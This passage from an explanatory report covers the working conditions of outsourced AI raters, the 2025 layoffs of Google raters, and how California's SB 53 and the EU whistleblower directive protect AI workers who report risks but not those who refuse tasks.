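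These conditions fall short of the process Christiano described to Collman, in which designers coach contractors and talk through difficult cases with them. Only 14% of respondents found the standards for keeping their jobs completely clear. One said that nobody gave them straight answers about what data the company was collecting or why. The survey doesn't refute Christiano, who was describing how a careful laboratory might work, but designers can't assume that an outsourcing firm will provide such conversations.

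Goreja (2025), in *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off*, summarises a WIRED report on what happened next. More than 200 raters, many of them at GlobalLogic, lost their jobs in August 2025. Many workers suspected the reason was their complaints about pay, job security and conditions, though one said the firm had told him the project was winding down. At least two filed complaints of retaliation with the US National Labor Relations Board. Google said that GlobalLogic or its subcontractors employed the workers and were responsible for their working conditions. It isn't clear whether Google has changed the rule on skipping again.

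### Who may report, and who may refuse

New AI laws protect some people who report a danger, but they do much less for people who decline a task. For example, California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, protects all employees who report violations of the law, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. If the report is about a catastrophic risk that involves no violation, the law protects only "covered employees", whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents.

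A confusing appeal form would fall far below the law's threshold for such a risk. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025) defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that employees can take their concerns to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people with authority over them at the company. Large developers must let covered employees report anonymously inside the company and send them monthly updates. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* adds that developers must tell officers and directors about these reports at least quarterly, except those a report accuses.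 This internal channel is somewhat like the panel for the housing project, but it handles reports about the company and doesn't decide who has to do a piece of work.

Most data workers probably fall outside the strongest protection. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the law applies only to employees with contracts under California law. That excludes independent contractors, who made up about a fifth of the workers in the survey. Even a rater employed in California by an outsourcing firm would have trouble qualifying as a covered employee, since raters seldom manage the risk of critical incidents. An older California law protects employees who refuse to take part in illegal activity, but it would help with the appeal form only if making the form harder to use were illegal.

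The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers more kinds of worker: employees, self-employed people, and the staff of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. It protects them if they report certain breaches of EU law that they learned about through their work, and the EU's AI Act extends this protection to reports of breaches of the Act itself. A rater at an outsourcing firm in Poland could therefore have protection that a freelance rater in California lacks. But the directive also protects only reporting, so a worker who declined a lawful but cruel question would have to rely on their contract or national employment law.

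Some employees are trying to win a right to refuse through bargaining. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reports that UK staff at Google DeepMind asked the company in May 2026 to recognise their unions. They object to Israeli and US military use of Google's AI, and their demands include an individual right to refuse to contribute to projects on moral grounds. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that organisers want this right in a collective agreement for about 1,200 employees in London, who had yet to vote on the union when Steinhorn wrote. Such an agreement probably wouldn't cover the contractors who rate Gemini's answers, since Google says they work for another employer.
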